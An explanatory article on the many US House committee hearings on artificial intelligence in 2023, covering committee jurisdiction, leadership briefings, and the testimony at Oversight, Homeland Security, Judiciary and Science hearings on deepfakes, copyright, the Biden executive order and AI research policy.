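# The US House of Representatives' AI hearings of 2023 and the task force that followed

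## Why did so many House committees hold AI hearings in 2023?

The United States House of Representatives does most of its detailed work in committees, each responsible for certain subjects. In 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, at least six committees held hearings on artificial intelligence (AI). They worked separately, without a common plan. In February 2024, Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up a bipartisan task force of 24 members to study AI for the whole chamber (Office of the Speaker, 2024).

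The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 caught Congress unprepared. ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. *The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse* (Goba, 2023) surveyed the House in February 2023 and quoted Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who had gone back to university to study machine learning: "We've all been stunned by ChatGPT." By then the Armed Services Committee had met on AI. The Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee planned hearings, a Homeland Security subcommittee chair had AI on his list of topics, and the Intelligence Committee planned to consult outside experts. The House leadership did not hold its first AI briefing for all members until April.

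Congress was less likely to pass a law soon. Republicans controlled the House, while Democrats held the Senate and the White House, so any AI bill needed support from both parties. A year later, Singh reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, US House Speaker Mike Johnson discuss AI's risk* that Congress had still made little headway.

### What a hearing can do

In a hearing, a committee invites witnesses to testify and answer members' questions. The formal purpose is to gather information for the committee, according to *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. House committees hold legislative hearings to consider potential legislation, oversight hearings to review how agencies carry out existing policy, and investigative hearings to examine alleged wrongdoing. These types overlap a good deal in practice. Hearings are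 open to the public unless the committee votes to close them.

A committee can hold a hearing before anyone has written a bill, and it has no duty to draft or vote on one afterwards. For a bill to advance, a committee normally has to mark it up, meaning that members debate and amend the text, and then report it to the full House. Both chambers must pass the bill before it goes to the President.

Hearings are easy for a House committee to hold. The chair, who comes from the majority party, has wide latitude over how to run them and needs neither a finished proposal nor the Senate's agreement. In 2023, members were still learning what AI was, and the two parties would have had to agree on any statute, so holding hearings was the obvious thing for committees to do.

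### Why AI belonged to no single committee

House Rule X assigns broad policy areas to each standing committee, so one topic often falls under several committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* illustrates this with roads. The Transportation Committee handles road construction, Appropriations handles annual funding, and Ways and Means handles the fuel taxes that help pay for roads. Energy and Commerce handles vehicle safety because it counts as consumer protection.

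AI had no entry of its own in Rule X and fell under even more of the existing ones. The Judiciary Committee handles copyright questions, such as those raised by training a chatbot on novels. Energy and Commerce has an interest if the chatbot's makers also collected personal data. Science oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Armed Services handles military uses of the technology. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on Science, said in June that AI had drawn lawmakers' attention "across many committees", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

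Rule X also separates legislative jurisdiction, the power to receive bills and report them to the House, from oversight jurisdiction, the power to review laws and programs. It directs every standing committee to conduct oversight continually in its subject areas. Committees guard their legislative jurisdiction closely. The Congressional Research Service's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* quotes one chairman: "Nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs." Oversight causes far less friction, according to the study, because the rules allow more overlap. Six committees could therefore hold hearings on AI without settling which of them had legislative jurisdiction over it.

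When a member introduces a bill, the Speaker, in practice through the House Parliamentarian, must refer it to every committee with a claim on part of it and name one as primary. Each referral also sets a precedent for later bills of the same type, which gives committees a reason to claim a new subject early. It is hard to show whether this motive drove the 2023 hearings. The R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023) described committees "jockeying for position", but it was referring to Congress as a whole. R Street, a think tank opposed to a new AI regulator, put more weight on the number of issues that the term "AI" covers.

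### The hearings of the year

The fullest count, the Washington policy firm TRP's *Federal Activity Tracker* (2024), lists 16 House hearings on AI in 2023, held by six committees. The list is unofficial, and a couple of its entries are hearings on competition with China in which AI was only part of the subject. Any such list should include Armed Services, which held two hearings with AI in their titles.

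Official records confirm several of the hearing dates, including 22 June, in the House Science Committee's printed transcript *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and 18 October, on the committee's event page *Joint Oversight & Investigations and Research & Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2023). The law firm Akin's notice about the first hearing of the year, *House Oversight Committee Holds Hearing on AI* (2023), is dated 8 March.

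| Date (2023) | Committee (subcommittee) | Chair | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Oversight (Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation) | Nancy Mace | Advances in AI: Are We Ready For a Tech Revolution? | Readiness for rapid advances |
| 9 March | Armed Services (Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation) | Mike Gallagher | Defense in a Digital Era | AI and IT in the Defense Department |
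| 17 May | Judiciary (Courts, Intellectual Property, and the Internet) | Darrell Issa | Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property: Part I | Copyright |
| 6 June | Judiciary (same subcommittee) | Darrell Issa | IP and Strategic Competition with China: Part II | Innovation and China |
| 22 June | Science (full committee) | Frank Lucas | Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest | Research and national policy |
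| 18 July | Armed Services (same subcommittee) | Mike Gallagher | Man and Machine: Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield | Military use |
| 14 September | Oversight (same subcommittee) | Nancy Mace | How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence? | Government use |
| 18 October | Science (Investigations and Oversight; Research and Technology) | Jay Obernolte, Mike Collins | Balancing Knowledge and Governance | Risk management |
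| 18 October | Energy and Commerce (Innovation, Data, and Commerce) | Gus Bilirakis | Safeguarding Data and Innovation | Data privacy |
| 19 October | Energy and Commerce (Energy, Climate, and Grid Security) | Jeff Duncan | The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Powering America's Energy Future | Energy and the grid |
| 19 October | Judiciary (same subcommittee) | Darrell Issa | Intellectual Property and Strategic Competition with China: Part 3 | IP theft and cybersecurity |
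| 14 November | Energy and Commerce (Communications and Technology) | Bob Latta | Leveraging AI to Enhance American Communications | Telecom networks |
| 29 November | Energy and Commerce (Health) | Brett Guthrie | Understanding How AI is Changing Health Care | Health care |
| 6 December | Oversight (same subcommittee) | Nancy Mace | White House Policy on AI | President Biden's executive order |
| 12 December | Homeland Security (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection) | Andrew Garbarino | Considering DHS' and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence | Security of AI systems |
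| 13 December | Energy and Commerce (full committee) | Cathy McMorris Rodgers | Leveraging Agency Expertise to Foster American AI Leadership and Innovation | Agencies' expertise |

The Energy and Commerce Committee held five of the 16 hearings, all in the last three months of the year. It was the only committee that set out to cover the economy sector by sector. The staff memo for its December hearing, *Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describes the autumn hearings as a series across the subcommittees. So there was planning in the House, but it did not extend beyond this committee.

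AI bills did not always go to the committees that held AI hearings. TRP lists 17 House AI bills from 2023, and eight of them went to Energy and Commerce, alone or with another committee. None went to Oversight or Judiciary, although those two had held six hearings between them. Financial Services, Foreign Affairs, House Administration and Intelligence all received AI bills, but TRP lists no AI hearings by any of them. The list may be incomplete, but the mismatch suggests that the hearings were a poor guide to which committees would later write the law.

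### McCarthy's briefings and Schumer's forums

Kevin McCarthy, the California Republican who became Speaker in January 2023, took an early interest in AI. The year before, he had taken a group of members to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a crash course. In late April 2023, he held a briefing for all members by two MIT professors, Antonio Torralba and Aleksander Mądry. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress* (Goba, 2023) reports that members called it an "AI 101 course". Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, said he got "a good description of the complexities of AI processing" but not much else from it.

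McCarthy wanted members to learn about AI before they legislated. "You want to gather all the information," he told Fox News (2023), and he argued for first bringing in "some of the brightest minds". He called the approach of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, "political", and doubted that Schumer, who had a flip phone, should be lecturing others on AI. Attendance at the briefings was voluntary, though Issa told Fox News (2023) that the Speaker encouraged members "in a very, very explicit way". In September, Grisales reported in *Sen. Schumer hopes legislation regulating AI can pass a divided Congress* that McCarthy also opposed a new agency to regulate AI, an idea then central to the Senate's discussions.

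At the April session, McCarthy told members that it "doesn't matter what committee you're on". That was a sensible reason for everyone to attend, but it left open which committee should do what afterwards, and the briefings gave no committee a task or a deadline. McCarthy's caution also suited the Republican chairs. In October, Lucas (2023) warned in *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas* that "rushing to regulate" could harm innovation, a view that allowed for many hearings but gave little reason to hurry with bills.

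Schumer chose a central plan for the Senate, announcing a series of "AI Insight Forums" in June 2023. He named Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, to run them with him. He said that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough (Miller 2023, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*). Nine private forums followed between 13 September and 6 December, on subjects that included copyright, national security and "doomsday scenarios". One purpose, according to Axios' *Schumer, humbled by AI, crafts crash course for Senate*, was to let senators ask basic questions without fear of looking ignorant, which is harder in a televised hearing.

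The House had nothing comparable to Schumer's AI forums in the Senate. Ambrose (2023) wrote in August that McCarthy "has not announced an analogous AI initiative", but noted that several House committees had taken up the subject. Schumer, who was hoping for House cooperation, told Grisales that he had described the forums to McCarthy in July, and that McCarthy was "enthusiastic" and thought the House "ought to do something on AI, as well". House rules would have let McCarthy, with the chamber's approval, draw members from several committees into a select committee on AI. The House had used a select committee in 2002 to prepare the Department of Homeland Security.

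The Senate's experience suggests that this lack of a plan was not the main reason the hearings were scattered. Senate committees kept holding their own AI hearings alongside the forums. In the week of the first forum, Axios (2023) counted four hearings on AI across Congress. When the last forum ended, Rounds said it was time for the committees "to actually step in". A House version of the forums might have given members a shared agenda, but it would probably not have reduced the number of committees with a stake in the subject.

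### Three weeks without a Speaker

McCarthy lost the speakership on 3 October 2023, when the House voted 216 to 210 to declare his office vacant, as the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2023) shows. Eight Republicans and 208 Democrats voted to remove him, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of October 3, 2023* (2023). Patrick McHenry, a North Carolina Republican, became acting Speaker, whose powers extended only to getting a new Speaker elected. The House chose Mike Johnson of Louisiana on the fourth ballot, on 25 October.

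The vacancy in the speakership stopped legislation on the House floor. Tom Wickham, a former House Parliamentarian, noted on 18 October that the chamber had done no legislative business there since McCarthy's removal (Wickham, 2023). Members could still introduce bills, including ones on AI, but McHenry declined to refer them to committees, according to the "Office of Speaker" chapter of *House Practice*, the official guide to procedure.

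Beyer, by then vice chair of the congressional AI caucus, complained on 16 October that everything had "slowed down to stop". MeriTalk's *House Tussles Slowing Down AI Work, AI Caucus Leader Says* reported that he had hoped Congress would pass two or three AI bills that year, including the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers shared access to computing power and data. The vacancy in the speakership can explain only part of that bill's delay, since it had been with the Science Committee since July.

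Committees can question witnesses without a Speaker, so the hearings continued. On 18 and 19 October, while the speakership was still vacant, House committees held four of the 16 hearings on TRP's list, making these the busiest two days of the year for AI hearings. At the Science session, Lofgren called it "a great day to be having this hearing" because members of both parties were working together, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

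In May 2023, when he was still a junior member of the Republican leadership, Johnson co-hosted a bipartisan dinner in Washington for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Axios (2024). He met Altman again as Speaker in January 2024.

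## What did the Oversight and Homeland Security hearings cover?

Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, held four hearings on AI in 2023 as chair of the Oversight Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation. The subcommittee oversees federal agencies' use of technology, so she could ask both how the government should use AI and how it should respond to AI used by others. She worked well with the ranking member, Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, and they had recently helped pass a law encouraging agencies to adopt encryption that quantum computers cannot break. At her first AI hearing, Mace described cybersecurity as one of the few areas where Congress could be "bipartisan and not crazy", according to the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023).

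### 8 March: "Are we ready for a tech revolution?"

Mace opened by calling for AI that was "ethical, transparent, and beneficial to all of society". She then said that ChatGPT had written every word of her statement so far, which she believed was a first for a committee hearing. The text was so general that neither party could object to it, and most of the discussion that followed was amicable.

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit he had founded to work on AI and other new technologies. He spoke mainly about China, which had announced that it would dominate AI by 2030, and called the competition "a national emergency". He wanted federal money for basic research, more skilled immigrants and strong American companies, with Congress left to "work on the edges where you have misuse". But he proposed requiring online platforms to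 know where content comes from, know who their users are, and publish how their algorithms work.

Schmidt's most alarming testimony was about the speed of war. He imagined a war lasting one millisecond, in which North Korea attacked the United States and China stopped the conflict. He could not see how anyone would build weapons and defenses reliable enough to run a war faster than people can make decisions, and he admitted he had no good solution. Kweisi Mfume, a Maryland Democrat, said that what he had heard "scared the hell out of me" and asked for more hearings.

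Aleksander Mądry, the MIT professor who briefed all House members the following month, described what he called an "AI supply chain". A few companies at the top of the chain can afford to train very large models. Many others build products on those models, such as a hiring tool that screens résumés using a chatbot's ability to summarize text. If one of the big models goes offline or has a hidden bias, every product that depends on it can be affected. Products that combine several companies' models are also harder to predict and audit, and it is unclear who is legally liable when one fails. This was probably the day's most useful testimony for someone drafting a law, because it raised the question of which company in the chain a rule should apply to.

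Merve Hickok, the Democrats' witness, chaired the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group. She answered the question in the hearing's title directly, saying, "My brief answer is no." She said the country lacked the laws, public education and government expertise to manage the change. She gave examples of harm that had already happened, including wrongful arrests after biased facial recognition and lower credit offers to women. The fourth witness, Scott Crowder of IBM, spoke mostly about quantum computing and asked for more federal research money.

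Mace asked Mądry whether AI could endanger humanity's existence or whether that was "just science fiction". He said he was not too worried about a "Terminator-style scenario". He feared a "more mundane" outcome in which companies built generative AI for profit and maximum use, much as they had built social media, and children trusted a chatbot instead of learning to reason. Schmidt had already told Mace that the industry was not working on the machines in the Terminator films. "Not yet," she replied, and he said it was not likely to. Both men were responding about the Terminator scenario, which is narrower than Mace's question about humanity's existence. Schmidt himself raised AI-designed viruses and wars beyond human control, but no member asked whether either could threaten humanity as a whole.

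Connolly doubted that Congress would act in time, saying it had been very reluctant to regulate social media. Mądry agreed that this was the danger, but he also warned against rushed rules. He suggested that the government start by asking companies what their algorithms were meant to achieve.

Mace closed by predicting that within five years, if it was not happening already, "AI will be programming AI, and then what's next?" By December 2026, less than four years later, AI was writing most of the leading AI companies' code and doing a growing share of their research.

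### 14 September: the government's own AI

For the second hearing, Mace called three officials from the Biden administration. The transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), contains some of the most concrete testimony of the series. Eric Hysen, chief information officer of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), said that a machine-learning model had flagged a suspicious pattern in the past crossings of a car at the San Ysidro border crossing in California. An officer sent the car for a second inspection, which found nearly 60 kilograms of fentanyl. Hysen also said that AI had enhanced old images in an investigation that identified 311 previously unknown victims of child sexual exploitation.

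Craig Martell, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, defined modern AI as "statistics at scale," in which a system gathers data about the past, builds a model from it and uses the model to predict the future. Every model will therefore sometimes be wrong. A vision system looking for trucks may label a school bus as one, so the military needs people around the system who can catch and correct the error. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, noted that the point of using AI to control a swarm of drones is speed, which leaves little time for anyone to step in. Martell answered that troops would train with a system until they knew when it was likely to fail, and that whoever decided to deploy it would be responsible. This approach relies on human judgment before the battle, and it does not solve the problem Schmidt had raised in March.

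Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, said everyone wanted AI systems to be safe and effective, but "nobody actually really quite knows how to do that". In her view, organizations could learn which questions to ask from NIST's framework for managing AI risks, but researchers still had to develop the tools to answer them.

Mace was more interested in missed deadlines. The AI in Government Act, which became law in December 2020, required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, to tell agencies how to buy and use AI. That guidance was more than two years late. Asked when it would arrive, Prabhakar said only, "We will get there." The government's personnel office was also more than a year late in working out how many federal employees had AI skills. Stanford researchers had found that many agencies had not published the lists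 of their AI uses required by a Trump administration executive order.

Mace also asked Prabhakar how often she had briefed the President on AI, what he had said, and whether he understood it. Prabhakar called his understanding "excellent" and said that he grilled her on the subject. These questions were more partisan than most of the March hearing, and they came more than six weeks before Biden signed his executive order. The complaint about the guidance was better founded, since the deadline was set by law and the administration had missed it.

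Connolly told the hearing that he and Mace, who were still legislating together, had got the AI Training Expansion Act, H.R. 4503, through the full Oversight Committee. The bill would have expanded AI training for employees across the executive branch, building on an AI training bill that the committee had approved in the previous Congress. TRP's list shows no AI bills going to Oversight in 2023, so it evidently omits this one. Although the bill was modest and had sponsors from both parties, it lapsed without becoming law when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

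### 8 November: deepfakes

The subcommittee planned its hearing on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound made with AI) for 24 October but postponed it, according to the event page for the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2023). The committee's transcript, *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024), shows that the hearing took place on 8 November. TRP's count of 16 House hearings leaves it out, so the total for the year was at least 17.

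The four witnesses were Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, a company that verifies digital images; David Doermann, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo; Sam Gregory, executive director of the organization WITNESS; and Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, whom the Democrats had chosen.

Both parties' leaders spoke mainly about pornography. Boys at a New Jersey high school had recently circulated AI-generated pornographic images of girls in their classes. Connolly cited a study that found that 96 percent of deepfake videos were pornography made without consent. He backed a Democratic bill to ban sharing such images. FedScoop's *AI deepfake detection requires NSF and DARPA funding and new legislation* reported that members of both parties agreed that the government should help regulate harmful deepfakes. Members could agree on this more easily than on AI in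 general because the victims were identifiable and the harm had already happened.

Mace also raised the problem of the "liar's dividend", which is that once people know convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss real evidence as fake. Ibrahim had seen something like it as an American diplomat, when governments at the United Nations tried to discredit real footage from war zones. He proposed attaching a record to each file showing when and how it was made or edited, using an open standard that Truepic had helped develop. Such a record can help prove that a picture is genuine, but it does much less against abuse like that in New Jersey, where the images do harm even if everyone knows they are fake.

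### 6 December: the executive order

By then President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, on 30 October. The order gave more than 50 federal bodies roughly 150 tasks, including hiring AI experts, making it easier for foreign specialists to immigrate, and coordinating enforcement of civil rights laws. It also started a pilot program to give researchers access to computing power. Two days later, OMB published a draft of its overdue guidance on how agencies should use AI.

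Most of the order applied to federal agencies, but its most disputed part applied to private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents special powers over the supply of critical goods, to require companies to tell the government when they were developing powerful new AI systems and to share safety test results. The rule covered what the order called "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could also help someone make biological or cyber weapons. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report them too, and American cloud providers had to report certain dealings with foreign customers.

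At the subcommittee's hearing on 6 December, Mace was doubtful but measured. She approved of the order mostly dealing with risky uses of AI rather than regulating the technology itself, which she called "a critical distinction". In the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2024), she calls the use of the Defense Production Act "extraordinary" but does not call it unlawful. Her main doubt was whether agencies would meet the order's deadlines, given how late the OMB guidance had been.

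Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, opposed government involvement in AI on principle, saying that private companies had invented programming languages such as Fortran without federal rules. Connolly replied that federal research had produced the internet and GPS. These examples supported public funding for research but hardly answered Burlison's objection to rules.

The five witnesses were less divided than the members. When Connolly asked whether the order was a good start, he recorded all of them as agreeing, although four of the five were the Republicans' choices. They differed over what was missing:

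- Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, thought that the bigger risk was the government adopting AI too slowly.
- Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, wanted companies to report harms caused by AI, as makers of medical devices already do. He opposed licenses for developers of large models because they would concentrate power in a few firms.
- Kate Goodloe of BSA, a software industry group, asked Congress to pass safeguards for companies that build or use high-risk AI.
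- Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies that sell to the government, feared that each agency would interpret OMB's draft differently and drive small firms away.
- Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist at Harvard and the Democrats' witness, wanted agencies to show that an AI system worked better than spending the same money on improving the existing one.

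Ho also gave an example of how a well-meant rule could cause problems. OMB's draft would have let people opt out of AI and have a human review their case. The Postal Service has used AI to read handwritten zip codes since 1965, he said, and if people could opt out, it would have to hire thousands of workers just to read digits.

In March, the statement that ChatGPT wrote for Mace called for "a clear legal framework to hold companies accountable". In December, Mace herself said that Congress should first work out how existing laws applied to AI, and she called on industry to take the lead on ethics.

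Criticism of the order sharpened on 21 March 2024, when the subcommittee met again for the House Oversight Committee's hearing *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Mace now said that the use of the Defense Production Act appeared to be "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal". She relied on a letter from the previous month in which the attorneys general of 20 states argued that the act lets a president promote production but not regulate a new technology. Connolly responded by quoting the Republicans' own witnesses, who had praised the order in December.

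Mace had discussed the same disputed provision in December. Since then, she had gained a legal argument against it, and the order's first deadlines had begun to take effect. She still welcomed the sections on hiring AI staff and buying AI from private firms. The parties still agreed on much of what the government should do with AI, but they disagreed over whether a president needed a new law from Congress to place duties on the companies developing it.

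### 12 December: securing AI and using it for defense

Six days after Mace's December hearing, a Homeland Security subcommittee examined the order's instructions to DHS and to its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and essential services such as power and transport. The chair, Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, called the order "the first step" in building security into AI and promised to oversee how the agencies carried it out, according to the transcript, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Not all Republicans, then, were hostile to the order. Its cybersecurity tasks fell mainly on agencies, which probably made them easier for a Republican chair to accept than the reporting rules for companies.

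Garbarino divided the work into two jobs. The first was to secure AI systems. Attackers can "poison" a model by tampering with the data it learns from, steal it by sending it many queries, or fool it with deliberately altered inputs. The second was to use AI to defend ordinary computer networks. Older security software looks for known malicious code, so hackers can evade it by changing a small part of their code. An AI tool can learn what normal activity on a network looks like and flag anything unusual. The order required DHS to run a pilot program that used AI to find and fix weaknesses in federal networks.

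The two jobs overlap, because attackers can also target any AI tool that defends a network. CISA had already published a plan covering both and, with its British counterpart, issued guidelines for developing AI securely. The order also directed DHS to set up an advisory board on AI safety and security.

All four witnesses came from companies, and they disagreed about how much of this work needed to be new. Ian Swanson, chief executive of Protect AI, compared an AI system to a cake that nobody would eat without knowing who baked it and what was in it. He doubted that any agency or business could produce a full list of the AI models it used. He wanted the government to create a standard "bill of materials" for AI, listing the data, algorithms and training behind each model. He also asked the government to protect the free, open-source software that most AI depends on, and to listen to start-ups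 as well as large companies.

Debbie Taylor Moore of IBM and Timothy O'Neill of Hitachi Vantara, a technology subsidiary of the Japanese manufacturer Hitachi, wanted CISA to build on what it already had. Moore asked it to carry out its existing plan, train its staff, find out where AI was already in use and share warnings through established industry groups. She said IBM had found ways to derail a train in security tests, which allowed it to devise protections before an attacker tried the same thing. O'Neill was mainly concerned that CISA would duplicate other agencies' work. NIST already had a framework for AI risks, and the order had assigned the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to build test facilities. If CISA created its own versions, manufacturers would have to satisfy several agencies.

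Garbarino leaned toward Moore and O'Neill, saying that AI was "software" at its core and that CISA should fit it into existing programs. Swanson, whose company sells security for AI, had a commercial interest in the opposite view. But he was right that an ordinary list of software components does not cover training data, which is what a poisoning attack targets.

Alex Stamos of the security company SentinelOne, a former security chief at Facebook, spoke about using AI for defense. He said American companies were "kind-of losing" their fight against hackers and estimated that they were paying criminals more than $2 billion a year in ransoms. Medium-sized firms now faced attacks of a quality he had once seen only from foreign governments, and could not hire the experts needed to stop them. He was optimistic that AI would let ordinary IT staff do more of that work. SentinelOne sells such tools,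 but the shortage of experts he described was real. He also asked the government to treat hacked companies as victims, and urged CISA to finish its rules for reporting attacks because financial regulators had imposed separate ones.

The order these witnesses were discussing lasted less than 15 months. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later, he told officials to review what agencies had done under it and undo anything that conflicted with his own AI policy. Biden had issued the order on his own authority, so Trump didn't need a vote in Congress to revoke it.

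## What did the Science, Judiciary and Energy and Commerce hearings cover?

The Judiciary, Science, and Energy and Commerce committees were responsible for the laws on copyright, research and consumer data, while the Oversight and Homeland Security subcommittees could question agencies about AI. In 2023 the Judiciary Committee examined whether AI companies were breaking copyright law. The Science Committee looked for ways to support AI research while keeping the technology safe. In Energy and Commerce, members of both parties said Congress should pass a national privacy law first.

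### 17 May: copyright

Darrell Issa, a California Republican, chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on intellectual property. He said his opening statement was written partly by ChatGPT and partly by staff, much as Mace had done in March. In the transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023), members of both parties sympathize with artists but are unsure what to do for them. The witnesses disagreed more sharply, over whether a company may copy protected works without permission to train a model and whether anyone can own what the model produces.

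American law normally requires permission to copy a copyrighted work. Fair use permits some unlicensed copying, and courts decide each case by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, explained that developers trained large language models on about a trillion words and image generators on hundreds of millions of images. Much of this material was copyrighted and gathered automatically from the web. A model learns grammar, facts and visual concepts from it, and developers can then adapt the model to a narrower job, such as finding cancer in mammograms, with far less data. He argued that training is fair use because the model learns facts and statistical patterns, which copyright does not protect.

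Sy Damle, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office now in private practice, argued that courts could handle AI as they had handled earlier technologies, without a new law. They had accepted home recording on VCRs, Google's scanning of books to make them searchable, and the reuse of software interfaces, but had rejected the music-sharing service Napster.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, asked how this argument would apply to Taylor Swift's songs. Damle said that downloading all of them could be fair use if the model only extracted unprotected facts, but that a chatbot that printed her lyrics might fall outside fair use. He said a new song in her style would not infringe, because copyright has never covered style, and that other laws would apply to an imitation of her voice. Callison-Burch compared the model to a teenager who learns to sing from Swift's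 records and infringes only by releasing an album too close to hers. Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, replied that he was not worried about "a middle school child taking over the music industry". He had identified the comparison's weak point, since market harm is part of the fair use test and one model can produce songs for millions of people.

The other three witnesses were artists. Ashley Irwin, president of the Society of Composers and Lyricists, asked for "consent, credit, and compensation", and the songwriter Dan Navarro and the photographer Jeffrey Sedlik asked for much the same. Sedlik, who made the most developed legal argument, said that copying a photograph into a training set is already an infringement, whatever the model later produces, unless the company can prove fair use on the facts. He added that photo agencies already sold licenses for AI training, so companies that copied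 for free were undercutting an existing market.

All three artists were willing to license their work at an agreed price, but nobody could say what the price should be. Callison-Burch estimated that dividing payments among everyone in a trillion-word collection would give each author two cents. A streaming service can count how often it plays a song, but there is no way to measure how much Stephen King or a stranger on Reddit contributed to an AI system's answer. Irwin thought licensing could work for music because every registered work already has an identifying number and collecting societies distribute royalties. Sedlik was also open to collective licensing. Navarro opposed any compulsory license because he wanted to be able to refuse. Issa suggested that payments might go to the copyright industry as a whole when no one could trace them to individual artists.

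The Copyright Office had recently said that it would protect only human authorship in works made with AI. Damle agreed that a picture made from a one-sentence prompt should have no copyright, but he thought that someone who repeatedly steered and edited the result should own it, as a photographer does after choosing the framing and settings. Sedlik rejected the comparison with photography. Issa worried that someone could use computers to generate trillions of songs and then accuse every later songwriter of copying one of them.

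The two sides came closest to agreeing on impersonation. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, played part of an AI-generated song imitating Drake and the Weeknd, which had been played more than half a million times on Spotify before its removal. Callison-Burch wanted Congress to consider the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their name and likeness, and Damle accepted that laws other than copyright might be needed. Callison-Burch also said that treating AI as a copyright issue "almost entirely misses the point". He thought the chance of mass unemployment was very small, but serious enough that Congress should have an emergency jobs program ready.

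Issa ended by observing that students learn from textbooks that somebody has paid for. William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, made a similar distinction in June 2025 when he ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, ruled for Meta on the evidence before him but warned that training could often be unlawful if it flooded the market with competing works. On ownership, a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that a copyrighted work must have a human author.

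### 22 June: research, openness and safety

Issa also sat on the Science Committee, where he raised the copyright dispute five weeks later. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who was presiding, had just suggested that fair use would solve it. He said that if developers could not train a model on the term "Super Bowl", it could not tell anyone when the game started. The term is a trademark, which copyright does not cover, so the example gave his argument little support. Issa objected that fair use was his own subcommittee's subject and asked whether anyone would defend taking everybody's work. Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, defended it only for open research that served the public.

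Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the committee, focused the hearing on the broader question of how Congress could support AI in the national interest. According to the House Science Committee transcript, none of the five witnesses thought that safety and innovation were in conflict, but they differed on what the government should do.

Jason Matheny, president of the research organization RAND, wanted the most oversight of the largest models. He argued that a serious accident could set AI back as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power, and that safety standards could help American firms win customers, as they had in aviation. He proposed that companies assess the risks before training a very large model and test it before release. They would also report training runs that used more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold Biden's executive order used four months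 later. Cloud companies with federal contracts would have to check who their customers were. He also proposed research into controls built into AI chips.

Delangue put more trust in openness. His platform hosted more than 200,000 models that anyone could use, and he argued that outsiders could find biases in open models that a company might miss in its own. He wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, as it does with software, and said that secrecy slowed the United States more than it slowed China. Matheny disagreed about the largest models and wanted them tested before publication. He said that people might use them to develop biological or cyber weapons, and that a company that has released a model openly is "unable to take it back". Delangue's case was strong for the small, specialized models that made up much of his platform, but it did not address Matheny's point that an open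 release is permanent. Lieu, who also sat on this committee, raised a commercial objection, asking how America could stay ahead if its competitors could copy its work.

Shahin Farshchi, a partner at the venture capital firm Lux Capital, was more concerned about competition. Training the most advanced models cost more than $100 million, and Google and Microsoft were investing in start-ups on condition that the start-ups spend the money on the investor's computers. Farshchi asked Congress to fund the National AI Research Resource, which the CREATE AI Act would have established. He also wanted bigger grants for the best researchers. Lux had invested in Hugging Face and other AI start-ups that stood to gain from cheaper computing, though university researchers were also short of computing power.

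Rumman Chowdhury, who would testify to Mace's subcommittee in December, argued that "brakes help you drive faster", since companies she had advised often shelved AI systems because they could not predict the results or tell whether they were legal. She wanted independent researchers to have access to companies' models, and legal protection for ethical hackers, who look for flaws to report them. At Twitter, she had invited the public to test the program that cropped photos, and they found that it tended to cut out people in camouflage, which her own team had not thought to check. She also proposed American participation in global oversight and a federal body that would advise existing regulators but have no regulatory powers of its own.

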